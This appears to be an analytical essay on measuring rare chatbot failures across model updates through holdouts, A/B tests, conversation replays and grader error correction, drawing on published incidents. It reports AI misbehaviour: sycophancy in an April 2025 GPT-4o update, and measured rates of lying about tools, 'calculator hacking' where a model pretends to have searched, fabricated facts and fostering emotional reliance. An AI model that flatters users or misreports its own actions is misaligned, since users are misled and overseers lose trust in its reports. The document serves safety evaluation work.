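A long-running holdout could help show whether the current model causes harm directly or whether the harm comes from long use. *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* describes how the online marketplace Etsy keeps 8% of traffic away from all changes for a quarter, then gives half of that group every change the company has adopted and compares the halves for several weeks. Etsy does this to estimate business value. A chatbot developer that did the same would have three groups at once: people still on the old model, people who have just moved to the new one, and people who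 have used the new models for months. If failures are as common in the second group as in the third, the current model is causing the harm directly. If they are less common in the second group, long use is the more likely cause.

### Changes that are harmful only together

Statisticians say that two changes interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects would predict. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a memory of past conversations and also a warmer tone. Each change alone raises the failure rate from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000. If they acted independently, the two together would give 1.21. But a warm chatbot that remembers a user's delusions may encourage them far more, and the actual rate with both is 3. (These figures are invented.)

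Whether A/B tests would catch this depends on how the company runs them. If it releases the memory first and then tests the warmer tone, the second test compares a rate of 1.1 with a rate of 3, which makes the problem obvious. If it tests each change on separate users and then releases both, no one in either test has both changes. If the two tests overlap at random, half the people with the warmer tone also have the memory. The tone test then compares an average rate of 2.05 with one of 1.05, which is enough to show a problem but not to identify its cause.

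*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) distinguishes interactions of this kind from collisions, in which two changes visibly break the product and engineers have to keep them apart. Interactions are harder to notice because everything appears to work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its April 2025 GPT-4o update, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Most practitioners think interactions between tests are rare. Martini cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected ones are rare and tiny, and Goetz-Weiss and Cai agree. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) adds that an apparent interaction more often turns out to be a bug than a real interaction. However, *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) uses data from three overlapping tests on a large video platform where earlier research had found interactions.

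Experience with websites may not carry over to chatbots, because two teams at an online shop often work on different pages, while a chatbot's model, instructions and memory all shape the same reply. It is also hard to rule out that two changes interact to affect how often a rare failure occurs. When two tests overlap, measuring an interaction takes about four times as much traffic as measuring an effect of the same size from a single change, because the company has to compare four groups instead of two.

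A holdout automatically measures the effects of interactions between changes, because everyone outside it has all the changes at once. But a company can catch many of these interactions earlier by testing the complete package before release. The holdout is therefore most useful for combinations that arise later, such as when another team adds a feature to a model that passed its own test months before.

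### Long-running holdouts at Twitter and Facebook

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used data from 2020 to compare this group, which had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. In six of seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada the increase was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals.

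Twitter had set up the holdout group to measure the quality of its timeline, and probably not to answer the question it was later used for. A chatbot developer that learns in month nine of a harm nobody had thought to look for could similarly search the stored conversations from both arms and count how often the harm occurred in each. It could also regrade conversations from an old A/B test, but these would cover only each user's first week or two.

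Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of news-feed ads since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53,083 users with and without ads in 2022 and offered them money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user without ads would have accepted $31.95, and the median user with ads $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant, and the survey had 80% power only for differences of $3.18 or more. Facebook's logs did show a clear effect on usage, with users who saw ads spending 9.4% less time on the site.

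A grader can find a dangerous reply in a chatbot's logs, but a company may have to survey users to learn whether they have become isolated or dependent. Facebook sent its survey to 9.6 million users and got 53,083 usable answers. Even a holdout of many millions of users may therefore yield only a small sample for the harms that take longest to develop.

Neither experiment compared chatbot models or counted a rare failure. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes something closer to a safety test. The company exempts a small share of rule-breaking posts from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. Because the test exempts individual posts rather than a fixed group of users, it would not reveal an effect that builds up in one person over months.

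### What spoils a holdout

Random assignment makes the two groups alike only at the start. Suppose the new model raises the failure rate among vulnerable users by 10% and also drives away 10% of them. The number of failures hardly changes (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), so the company sees no problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for uneven departures by comparing how long people in each group had been on Facebook. The medians differed by 11 days, out of more than 11 years. They also added hypothetical missing users with extreme answers, and the result remained statistically insignificant. Facebook assigns each new account to a group when the user joins, so both groups keep gaining members. A chatbot developer can do the same, and should also report how many people left each group.

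Users can also move between arms. Martini advises against holdouts for people who are not logged in, because they change devices and their cookies expire. If a fifth of the holdout's conversations go to the new model, a true rate ratio of 2.6 would be measured as 2.0.

After six months, each arm of a chatbot holdout has its own store of past conversations, which the chatbot may draw on when it replies. The difference between the arms then reflects both the current model and users' conversations with earlier models. This is the right comparison for measuring total harm. But if the company withdraws the new model, its users will keep their histories, and their failure rate may not return to the holdout's level.

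The old model also becomes outdated. Martini warns that a frozen recommendation model does worse as its training data goes stale, which makes the new version look better than it is. Similarly, an old chatbot might have no information about a recent drug warning, and its failure rate could rise even though nobody has changed it.

Spillover between users is a serious problem on social networks. People in Twitter's chronological group still saw posts shared by people with the ranked timeline, and Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured difference too small. Chatbots mostly don't have this problem, except when people misuse them deliberately. Someone with several accounts can work out which one has the more permissive model and send all their harmful requests there, which makes the difference between the arms look too large.

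Safety patches are harder to handle. If a company discovers a dangerous behaviour and adds a filter to the new model only, that model may look safer than the old one even though the underlying model is worse. Adding the filter to both arms keeps the comparison fair but slows it down. A filter that blocks 90% of failures in both arms leaves a tenth as many to count, so the comparison takes ten times as long. Etsy lets changes that must reach everyone bypass its holdout. Safety patches for a chatbot clearly belong in that category, and the company can record the date of each patch and analyse the periods before and after it separately.

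Finally, the company may want to retire the old model. *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, from Statsig, another maker of testing software, points out that every feature released with a holdout commits engineers to maintaining two versions of the code. A chatbot developer must also keep computers running the old model. If it retires the original after six monthly releases, the holdout ends when the failure rate is 1.8 times the original model's, and it can't track the next four releases. A reverse test needs only a stored copy of the original to run for a few days.

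### Finding the release responsible

A holdout measures the combined effect of many releases, so a company needs further tests to find the one that raised the failure rate. It can use a binary search, starting with a test that randomly assigns users to the original model or the fifth release. If the fifth release fails as often as the original, the rise came later, and the next test uses a release between the fifth and the tenth. If a single release caused the whole rise to 2.6 times the original rate, four tests of under 2 million conversations each would be enough to find it. The company should use more traffic than this, because one wrong result would send the rest of the search to the wrong releases.

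If each release instead raised the failure rate by 10%, the fifth would fail 1.6 times as often as the original, and detecting that would take about 8.5 million conversations. The differences get smaller as the search narrows, so isolating one release would take between 110 million and 260 million conversations. Because no single release is responsible, the company would do better to return to a much earlier model or look for something all the releases had in common, such as a flaw in how it trains them.

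The company can do some of this work without exposing anyone by replaying the same past conversations through every stored release, as Williams and colleagues did with new models. A replay would not reproduce harm that depends on months of contact with one model.

Changes released at the same time have no order to search through. *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Stein and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing their joint effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A change's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the company could have added the changes. In the example of memory and tone, each change adds 0.1 if it comes first and 1.9 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.0, half the total rise of 2.

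That division is fair, but it is a poor guide to what to withdraw. Removing either change would lower the failure rate by 1.9, almost the whole rise, so the company could keep the one users value more and withdraw the other. The method also requires an estimate for every combination of changes, and ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

### Size and length

Statisticians have worked out how to balance a holdout's benefits against its costs for a related problem in medicine. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment makes high-risk patients look safer than they were. A new score based on those patients' records would therefore underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose treating some patients without the score and basing the next score on them. With n patients in the holdout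 out of a total of N, the cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n holdout patients.

A single best holdout size exists under four assumptions. Outcomes for patients without a score must not depend on how many such patients there are. More data must improve the score, with diminishing returns. A score based on enough data must do better than no score, and one based on very little data must do worse. For pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated a best holdout of about 10,000 out of 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. They advise erring on the large side, because outcomes can worsen steeply when the holdout is too small.

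These figures don't transfer to chatbots, because the medical holdout produces a better score for everyone else, while a safety holdout can only raise an alarm. But the trade-off is similar. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a holdout with share h allows about 9/h excess failures before detection. Let q be the chance that the update is harmful in this way, T the number of conversations during the whole holdout, and b the loss from using the old model in one conversation, measured in failures. The expected cost is then roughly

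9q/h + bhT,

which is lowest at **h = √(9q/(bT))**.

Suppose q is 10%, the holdout lasts for 900 million conversations, and a million conversations without the improvements are as bad as one failure. The best share is then about 3%. A holdout that lasts four times as long should have half that share. The least reliable input is b, since it is hard to say how many missed improvements equal one dangerous reply.

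Companies seem to choose the size and length of their holdouts by convention. Coleman (2021) writes in *Introducing Holdouts* that Facebook's teams held back 1–5% of users and started a new group every six months. Martini considers 1% too small for almost any company without Facebook's traffic, and it is even more likely to be too small for detecting rare failures. If a model has 10 million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 100,000, a 1% holdout will contain one failure a day on average.

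Xu and colleagues observed that most long-term holdouts at LinkedIn ended without anyone learning anything. A company can guard against this by writing down in advance which harm it is looking for, how long that harm takes to develop and how many failures it needs to count. Checking the results every week raises the risk of a false alarm unless the company adjusts its threshold.

### Keeping people on a model that may be less safe

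If the new model is safer, as companies usually expect, a holdout harms the people in it. When an update halves a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a 1% holdout causes about 45 extra failures over 90 days, and a 10% holdout causes about 450.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that their design looks ethically doubtful. Their main defence is that there is no good alternative, because without a holdout every patient gets a worse score. They accept that this argument fails where it would be intolerable for even one person to go without a score. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because alternatives often exist. An A/B test before release can detect an immediate rise in failures, and an occasional reverse test can detect a gradual one. The case for a standing holdout is strongest for harm that develops slowly, which a short test cannot detect.

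What the company hopes to learn also matters. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes how TikTok withheld a 2021 safeguard against filter bubbles from about 15 million Americans to learn how much it reduced daily use. An internal review of one 16-year-old's account noted that, by design, the protections did not apply to him, and recommended shrinking the group to below 1%. A group that size would have been ample, because with 1.5 million people TikTok could have measured the share active on a given day to within a tenth of a percentage point.

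Medical researchers hold that a trial may assign patients at random only while experts are unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. TikTok was withholding something it had built as a protection. A developer comparing two general-purpose models may not know which is safer, but its uncertainty shrinks with every release that fixes a known danger. If it keeps the holdout frozen anyway, it should at least give those users every fix that works outside the model, and move them to the new model as soon as evidence shows the old one is worse.

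Leaving teenagers and people with signs of mental illness out of the holdout would put them all on the new model. That would protect them if the old model is more dangerous. But if the new model is more dangerous, the company would have no comparison group of similar users to help it notice the harm.

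## What have releases of language models shown?

Developers have published only a few detailed accounts of updates that made a chatbot worse. In the best-documented case, OpenAI ran an A/B test before release and users liked the new model, but the test did not measure the behaviour that went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later.

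The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, the freshness of the training data and the use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs-up data had probably increased sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

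The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a *New York Times* investigation by Kashmir Hill, whose sources at OpenAI told her that users in the test were also more likely to return daily.

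Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release checks measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from the complaints that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday 28 April began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the update probably reached hundreds of millions of people in less than a week.

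### Why a larger test would not have helped

The A/B test used the combined model, so people in the test were presumably already getting sycophantic answers. OpenAI missed the problem because it measured how much users liked the answers, and sycophancy can make people like answers more.

Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 81%. With 10,000 ratings per arm, that difference is 1.8 standard deviations from zero, and a cautious team might dismiss it as chance. With a million, it is 18 standard deviations from zero and would count strongly in favour of release.

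A small test that measured sycophancy would probably have detected the increase. OpenAI has not said how often the old and new versions gave sycophantic answers, but suppose the share rose from 2% to 4%. By the square-root formula, a test with an even split would need only about 900 graded conversations per arm to detect this with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations is much harder to detect.

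A holdout that used the original measures would have misled OpenAI in the same way, and its results would have come only after the release. People with the new version would have given more thumbs-up ratings and returned more often than the holdout group. Their approval might have faded eventually, since OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The results of Facebook's experiment with fewer quality protections did reverse in this way, but only after more than a month, whereas ChatGPT's users exposed the problem in two days. A holdout with a sycophancy grader would have detected the problem almost at once, though nearly everyone would already have had the new model.

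The testers were right this time, but one success does not show how reliable they are. OpenAI has not published how often they object to a model that turns out to be fine. Still, when testers say that a model feels wrong but cannot say why, a company can ask people to read answers from both arms without telling them which model wrote each one. If the readers can describe a consistent difference, the company can write a grader for it and count how often it appears in each arm.

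OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback. These volunteers may notice a fault that nobody thought to measure, but they are not a random sample of users.

### Safety measurements in later A/B tests

By November 2025, OpenAI was measuring some harmful responses during its A/B tests. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes early results for mental health, emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and self-harm. OpenAI warned that the error bars were wide because these responses are very rare and the tests were fairly small.

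The measurements suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant encouraged emotional reliance more often than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI had low confidence in this result, but its offline evaluations also suggested it. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the model still did better than the August version, and continued measuring after launch. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the A/B test showed an improvement on emotional reliance with high confidence.

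The test needed more graded responses. Williams and colleagues later measured harmful emotional reliance in 12.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 Thinking. If the rate for an Instant model is similar, detecting a 50% rise would take about 485,000 graded responses per arm. ChatGPT could produce that many responses very quickly, so it is more likely that grading them cost too much or that OpenAI wanted to limit how many people had the new model. OpenAI could have run a larger A/B test before release.

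OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on offline self-harm evaluations, including simulated multi-turn conversations. OpenAI then looked at live experiments and saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the offline and live results differed.

Both results could be correct, because the offline evaluations use unusually difficult conversations. But failing to see an increase is weak evidence that there was none unless the test was large enough to detect one, and OpenAI did not give its size. If OpenAI graded 100,000 responses per arm and the true rate rose from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000, the test would have had a more than 80% chance of missing this 50% rise. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1.2 million responses per arm.

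OpenAI did not mention keeping a holdout group on GPT-5.2 Instant after the launch. Without one, its later monitoring could only compare the new model's results with the old model's earlier results.

### Replaying old conversations through the new model

Williams and colleagues tried to predict failure rates before anyone had used the new model. They sampled messages from ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after the sampled message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders counted the known kinds. After the release they applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the results.

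The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the final forecasts after the release because they had improved their method, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

The most favourable result is for predicting whether a failure becomes more or less common. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 changes. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which it collects from conversations that earlier models handled badly, predicted it correctly in seven.

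That gap is partly due to one category. No model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so that set predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each prediction as wrong. Without extremism, the replays correctly predicted nine of the ten changes and the challenging prompts seven. On the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the replays were right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, which is close to chance.

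Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only which changes the replay predicts. In the published figures, the replays predicted a change of at least that size 12 times and got the direction right in 10. This is still good, but both times they were wrong, they predicted an improvement when the rate was flat or rising, which is the more dangerous mistake.

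The forecasts of actual rates were less successful, and overall did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The replay forecasts were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine where it changed less.

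| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

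The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted that this would almost disappear, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own traffic again. This should have removed the errors if they came from using old conversations, but most of the largest ones remained. The main cause was therefore a difference between the replay and the real product. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

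An A/B test doesn't have this problem because it uses the real product. With an even split, it needs about 45,000 graded responses per arm to detect the rise in calculator hacking and about 69,000 per arm to detect the rise in emotional reliance. Both numbers a little more than double if the company tests all 20 categories.

The replay's greatest advantage over an ordinary A/B test may be the open-ended audit. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited replays of that model and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. In April 2025, OpenAI had neither this kind of check nor a measure of sycophancy. But a single, fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of what else the audit would find. A company could also run the same audit on both arms of an A/B test.

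Replays are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations as evaluations, a similar share of replays, and at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations. However, Williams and colleagues replayed only one response at a time, so the method would miss harm that develops as a user and the new model react to each other.

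People outside OpenAI can't run an A/B test on ChatGPT, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 64% of the time, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to justify approving or blocking a release.

OpenAI has since included estimates from ordinary traffic in its pre-release documents, and did so again for GPT-5.5. These estimates are a useful addition to the difficult test sets. Before release, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 on its challenging prompts, but GPT-5.4's measured rate of hateful content in ordinary use was more than twice that of GPT-5.2.

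### Why the previous month is a poor control group

Williams and colleagues took the real rates for GPT-5.2 from a sample between 11 December and 31 January, and those for GPT-5.4 from a sample between 12 and 26 March. Users might have asked for different things in March, so the new model may not have caused the whole rise in hateful content or emotional reliance. Keeping a random group of users on GPT-5.2 in March would have shown how much of the rise was due to the model.

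This matters because the weekly rates Williams and colleagues measured typically varied more within a deployment than between models. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and some is probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week. If graders labelled one response in each, a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve by chance.

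More traffic reduces the part due to chance but does nothing about real changes over time. Let X₀ and X₁ be the numbers of failures before and after the release, and let τ be the typical change in the logarithm of the failure rate from one period to another, for reasons unrelated to the new model. If the two periods vary independently, the logarithm of the measured rate ratio has a variance of about

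**1/X₀ + 1/X₁ + 2τ².**

The first two terms shrink as the company counts more failures, while the third stays the same. Suppose the failure rate typically differs from its average by 20%, so τ is 0.2. Even with unlimited traffic, the standard deviation is √0.08, or 0.28. To keep false alarms at 5%, the company could raise an alarm only if the measured rate rose by about 59% (e^(1.645 × 0.28) ≈ 1.59). It would have an 80% chance of raising one only if the new model doubled the failure rate.

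In a randomised test the third term disappears, because both arms run at the same time. With enough traffic, an even split can therefore detect a 10% rise, but a before-and-after comparison under these assumptions can't, however long it runs.

Even if the variation came from OpenAI's prompts rather than its users, the before-and-after comparison has the same problem, because the two months would differ in more than the model. In an A/B test or a holdout, the company can change the prompt in both arms at once, as it can with a safety patch.

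### Faults in the servers

A comparison with a control group can also miss a fault that both arms share. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the servers and software that ran the models, and the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic did not report any safety failures, but a fault of this kind could cause them.

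The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected repeatedly.

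Anthropic normally tries changes on a small canary group first, but neither the canary group nor its evaluations revealed the bugs. It said its evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month.

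The first bug affected 0.8% of requests, so an ordinary A/B test would have had little chance of finding it. If 1% of answers are normally bad and the wrong server doubles that rate, the overall rate rises only to 1.008%, and detecting the rise takes about 19 million graded answers per arm. Comparing misrouted requests directly with the others takes only about 900 misrouted requests, but Anthropic would have needed to record which kind of server handled each request. Requests were not randomly assigned to servers, so a difference would have been a reason to investigate, not proof that the wrong server caused it.

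The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It affected both Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. If Anthropic had kept a holdout on Opus 4, both arms would have become worse and the comparison might have shown no difference. A canary on the new server settings would have caught this bug if the company had counted unexpected characters, because such errors should almost never happen. Anthropic has since added a test for them.

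The following spring Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes overlapped:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default, and it reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
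- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter answers, and it withdrew the instruction four days later.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The company found the effect of the third change only by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

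A separate random assignment for each change would have made the three effects much easier to tell apart. Detecting a fall in the success rate on coding tasks from 70% to 67% due to shorter answers would take about 3,000 tasks per arm, though it is difficult to judge whether a real task succeeded. To measure the effect of deleting reasoning, Anthropic would have had to look only at sessions that had been idle for an hour, since other sessions would dilute the effect. Anthropic has promised more gradual releases for changes that could make the model less capable. These will allow a fair comparison if Anthropic randomly chooses who gets each change first.

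### A habit that grew over several releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that grew from one model to the next. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, which OpenAI did not consider alarming. The company and its users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 used such words even more often.

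An A/B test between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would easily have revealed the first increase in the use of "goblin" and "gremlin" if someone had thought to count them, since counting words doesn't require a grader. OpenAI checked only after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the two words in their search. A holdout kept on GPT-5 would have shown the total increase over all the later releases.

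OpenAI found the cause by checking which users received responses that mentioned goblins. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward meant to make that personality playful had favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause.

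## How are rare failures counted accurately?

The sample sizes so far assume that a grader reads every conversation without error and that conversations fail independently. In practice, graders make mistakes, a few users account for many of the failures, and few companies can afford to grade every conversation. Each of these problems can multiply the traffic a test needs.

### False positives

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the company observes

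**observed rate = θs + (1 − θ)f.**

When failures are rare, nearly all conversations are harmless, so false flags can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. If the new model doubles the failure rate from 1 to 2 per 100,000, flags rise only from 11 to 12 per 100,000. The square-root formula then gives 28 million conversations for a half-and-half test, compared with 3.6 million if there were no false flags.

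| False positive rate | Flags per 100,000, old and new model | Share of the new model's flags that are real | Conversations for a half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 100% | 3.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 and 3 | 67% | 6.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 and 12 | 17% | 28 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 and 102 | 2% | 250 million |

With one false positive per 10,000, a 1% canary or holdout would take 72 days instead of nine.

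Missed failures do much less harm than false positives. A grader that misses half the failures in both arms, but never raises a false positive, only doubles the traffic needed. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much a grader's errors affect the test. The grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 is right 99.99% of the time, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns that graders that accept most answers look accurate when the model is usually correct, even if they can barely tell a good answer from a bad one.

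*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a test of 21 graders for an educational AI product on 2,482 cases. At first the graders flagged 7.7% of cases on average. After calibration, the median grader flagged one case (0.04%). The cases were unlabelled, so some of the flags may have been correct. But even the eight graders that flagged nothing could, by the rule of three, have a false positive rate as high as 1 in 830, which is more than 100 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

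A company can try to subtract the false positives. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders:

**θ = (observed rate − f)/(s − f).**

If the grader flags 12 transcripts per 100,000 and its false positive rate, f, is 10 per 100,000, the estimated true rate is 2 per 100,000. If f is actually 11, the true rate is 1, so the correction works only if the company knows f very precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from transcripts labelled by both people and the grader. To measure a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%, people would have to label about a million harmless transcripts. Even then, the error would be as large as the rise the company is looking for. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*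 shows that grading more transcripts automatically does not reduce this uncertainty.

The same problem affects tests against a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, f + (s − f) × limit, so a limit of 2 failures per 100,000 becomes 12 flags per 100,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small expert-labelled set with a much larger one labelled only by the grader. If the expert-labelled set were 1,000 random transcripts, it would almost certainly contain no failures this rare, so it could not be used to estimate how many the grader misses.

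### When the grader favours one model

Random assignment gives both models the same kinds of users, but the models can still write differently. The grader may therefore misjudge one model's replies more often than the other's.

If the grader's false positives are equally common in both arms, they cancel when the company subtracts one rate from the other. If they are not, the test can favour the worse model. Suppose the new model writes more plainly, so the grader wrongly flags only 8 of its harmless conversations per 100,000 instead of 10. If real failures double from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the total flagged still falls from 11 to 10. In a one-week A/B test with 35 million conversations per arm, the company would count about 3,850 flags for the old model and 3,500 for the new one. The difference is four standard deviations from zero, in the wrong direction, and more traffic would make this wrong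 result more statistically significant.

Grading errors have reversed a model comparison on exam questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's labels put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). A second grader also wrongly ranked Gemma below Qwen. Both graders were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

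Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the comparison less accurate, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The best method used separate human labels for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the graders seemed to judge both about equally well, but the raw labels still put Gemma 4 to 5 points behind. These results show that a company should measure its grader's errors separately for each model, but they can't show how often a comparison of rare safety failures would reverse, because wrong answers are common in these exams.

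### Reviewing the flagged conversations

The most practical remedy for false positives is to check every flagged conversation again. If a test splits 3.6 million conversations evenly between the old and new models, the grader with one false positive per 10,000 would flag about 198 conversations with the old model and 216 with the new one. A small team could read all 414. It would find about 18 real failures with the old model and 36 with the new one, which is enough to detect the doubling. Without this second check, the company would have to collect and grade about 25 million more conversations to detect it.

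The second review can make some mistakes. If it removes 95% of the false positives and keeps 90% of the real failures, the test needs about 5.6 million conversations. The company should mix conversations from both arms and hide which model wrote each reply, because reviewers who expect the new model to be safer may judge it more leniently.

Reviewers can't correct for failures the grader never flagged. If the grader catches 90% of the old model's failures but only 45% of the new model's, the new model could fail twice as often and still have the same rate of flagged failures. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably not contain a single missed failure, so checking one won't reveal the problem. The company can instead set the grader to flag ten times as many conversations and have reviewers sort them, which means reading about 4,000 transcripts.

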